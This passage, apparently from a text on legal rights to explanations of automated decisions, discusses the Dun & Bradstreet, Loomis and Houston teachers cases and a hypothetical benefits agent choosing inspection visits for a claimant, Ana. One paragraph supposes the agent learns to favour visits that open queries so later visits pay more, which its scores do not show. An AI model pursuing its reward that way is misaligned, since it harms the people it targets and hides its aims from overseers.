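A court may need details that would overwhelm the person affected. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that when an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore see the whole formula while CK received a short explanation. The ruling also meant that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with EU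 law.

American courts have approached the problem through the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, the commercial program discussed earlier, whose developer kept secret how it weighted the inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and records used for the score, even though he could not see how the program combined them.

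The court did limit how the score may be used. Judges must receive written warnings about its weaknesses, must not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Those reasons give an appeal court something to review, but they may not be faithful to how the judge actually decided. A judge who has seen "high risk" can write a plausible justification without mentioning the score, and may not know how much it mattered.

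A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district used a private company's software to score teachers and relied on the scores in dismissals. The teachers could not reproduce their scores because the company kept its calculations secret. The judge found that they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes and let their due process claim go to trial. The judge added that the district could respect the company's secret by not using the scores for such decisions. The parties settled before the court gave a final ruling on the claim.

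The two cases differ on whether it is enough to check the inputs. In Houston, checking the inputs would not have revealed an error in the calculation. Neither ruling creates a general right to an explanation. US federal law has no such right either, although it requires reasons for decisions in particular fields such as credit.

### Which decision an agent has to explain

CK could identify one score and one refusal, but an agent may harm someone through a series of actions, none of which looks serious alone.

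Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to decide every three months which households an inspector should visit. Its reward is the money recovered from overpayments, minus the cost of the visits. Training has produced a readable policy that gives a household 2 points for each missing document, 1 for each recent change in income and 3 for each open query from an earlier visit. Any household with at least 4 points gets a visit. The table shows the record of one claimant, Ana.

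| | Missing documents | Income changes | Open queries | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| June | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| September | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In March, the inspector opens a query about a payslip. Ana sends the payslip, but nobody closes the query. In September she is at work when the inspector calls, and an official suspends her payments because she missed the appointment.

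The AI Act would probably treat this agent as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes a system that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk, even though a person then decides whether there was fraud. Ana already receives benefits, but the same category includes systems used to reduce or revoke them.

It is less clear what the office would have to explain. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act both refer to "a decision" with significant effects. The suspension has such effects, but an official made it and gave a missed appointment as the reason, so the office could say that the agent played no part in it. The agent chose the visits, but a court might not consider the effects of one visit significant enough. Unless a court treated the visits and the suspension as a single process, Ana could lose her income without a right to learn why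 the inspector kept coming.

Even if the office has to explain the visits, the explanation depends on which visit it covers. The September visit happened mainly because of the open query, which supplied 3 of the 4 points. But the query existed only because of the March visit, which an explanation of the September visit alone would leave out. With one fewer income change in March, Ana would have had 3 points, so there would have been no visit and no query. If nothing else had changed, she would then have had only 1 point in June and in September.

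AIRS does not necessarily solve this, because it ranks steps by their importance to the agent's reward. The step that matters most to the office's finances may not be the one that harmed Ana most.

The agent's aim is also part of the explanation. It learned to maximise its return over many months, so it may have come to favour visits that open queries and so make later visits more profitable, which the points would not show. The office could at least tell Ana that the agent selects visits to recover as much money as possible over time, which is arguably one of the "principles actually applied". If the agent also makes some visits at random to keep learning, it may have chosen a visit by chance, and a list of features would be a false explanation.

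### Two explanations of the same visit

Suppose the office replaces the points with a prototype component. In March, Ana's record has a similarity of 1.61 to a stored household labelled "visit" and 0.22 to one labelled "wait", so the inspector visits. The table shows what each component could offer.

| | Feature-based reason | Prototype-based reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A missing document and two income changes led to the March visit. One fewer change would have prevented it. | Her record was more like that of a household labelled "visit". |
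| Overseer | An open query supplies 3 of the 4 points needed for another visit. | Ana's record matched the same stored household in June and September. |
| Court | The complete rule, which it can compare with the law. | The earlier case that the agent treated as similar. |

The feature-based reason is more useful to Ana than the prototype. If one of the income changes was only a correction to a form, she can say so and ask the office to cancel the visit. From the prototype, she learns that she resembles somebody but not in what respect, so she does not know which fact to dispute. The office could test changes to her record, but it could do the same with a black box, so the prototype would add little.

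Ana would have to see the other household's income, family details and perhaps its inspection result to judge the likeness for herself. Removing the names may not protect that household, since neighbours in a small town could recognise a family with five children and a farm. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the office would have to give the disputed record to the authority or a court, and Ana might never see the example her explanation depends on.

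The office could avoid this by training the agent with invented households as its prototypes. It could not show Ana an invented household while the agent still used a real one, because the explanation would not describe the comparison that led to the visit.

The overseer can see the fault in the rule, which is that an unclosed query can bring an inspector back every three months. The repeated match with one stored household is a useful warning, but the overseer would still have to work out that the query was responsible. Prototypes may do better with unusual cases, because a household that resembles none of the examples might deserve a closer look, whereas the points system would treat its total like any other. Neither component shows how many visits are unnecessary, which the overseer can learn only from inspection results.

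The court must decide whether the office had lawful grounds for the visit, and neither reason is enough to establish that. "Three points for an open query" does not show that any law allows a visit for that reason, or that anyone considered Ana's payslip. A feature that is correlated with overpayment may not be a good reason for a visit, let alone a lawful one. For example, income changes are common among people with irregular work. If most of those people belong to one ethnic group, using income changes to select people for visits could lead to unlawful discrimination. To check for this, the court would need figures on whom the office inspects.

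The prototype looks more like a legal argument because courts also reason from earlier cases, but it doesn't say which facts make the two cases alike or why those facts matter, as a lawyer citing a precedent must. It shows only that someone once labelled the stored household "visit". If inspecting that household was unlawful, the agent may be repeating the mistake.

An official would therefore have to supply the legal reasons. As with the judge in *Loomis*, an official who writes those reasons after Ana complains may produce a good justification that played no part in the decision. The court would need the version of the policy that chose the March visit and a record, made at the time, of the legal ground for using it.
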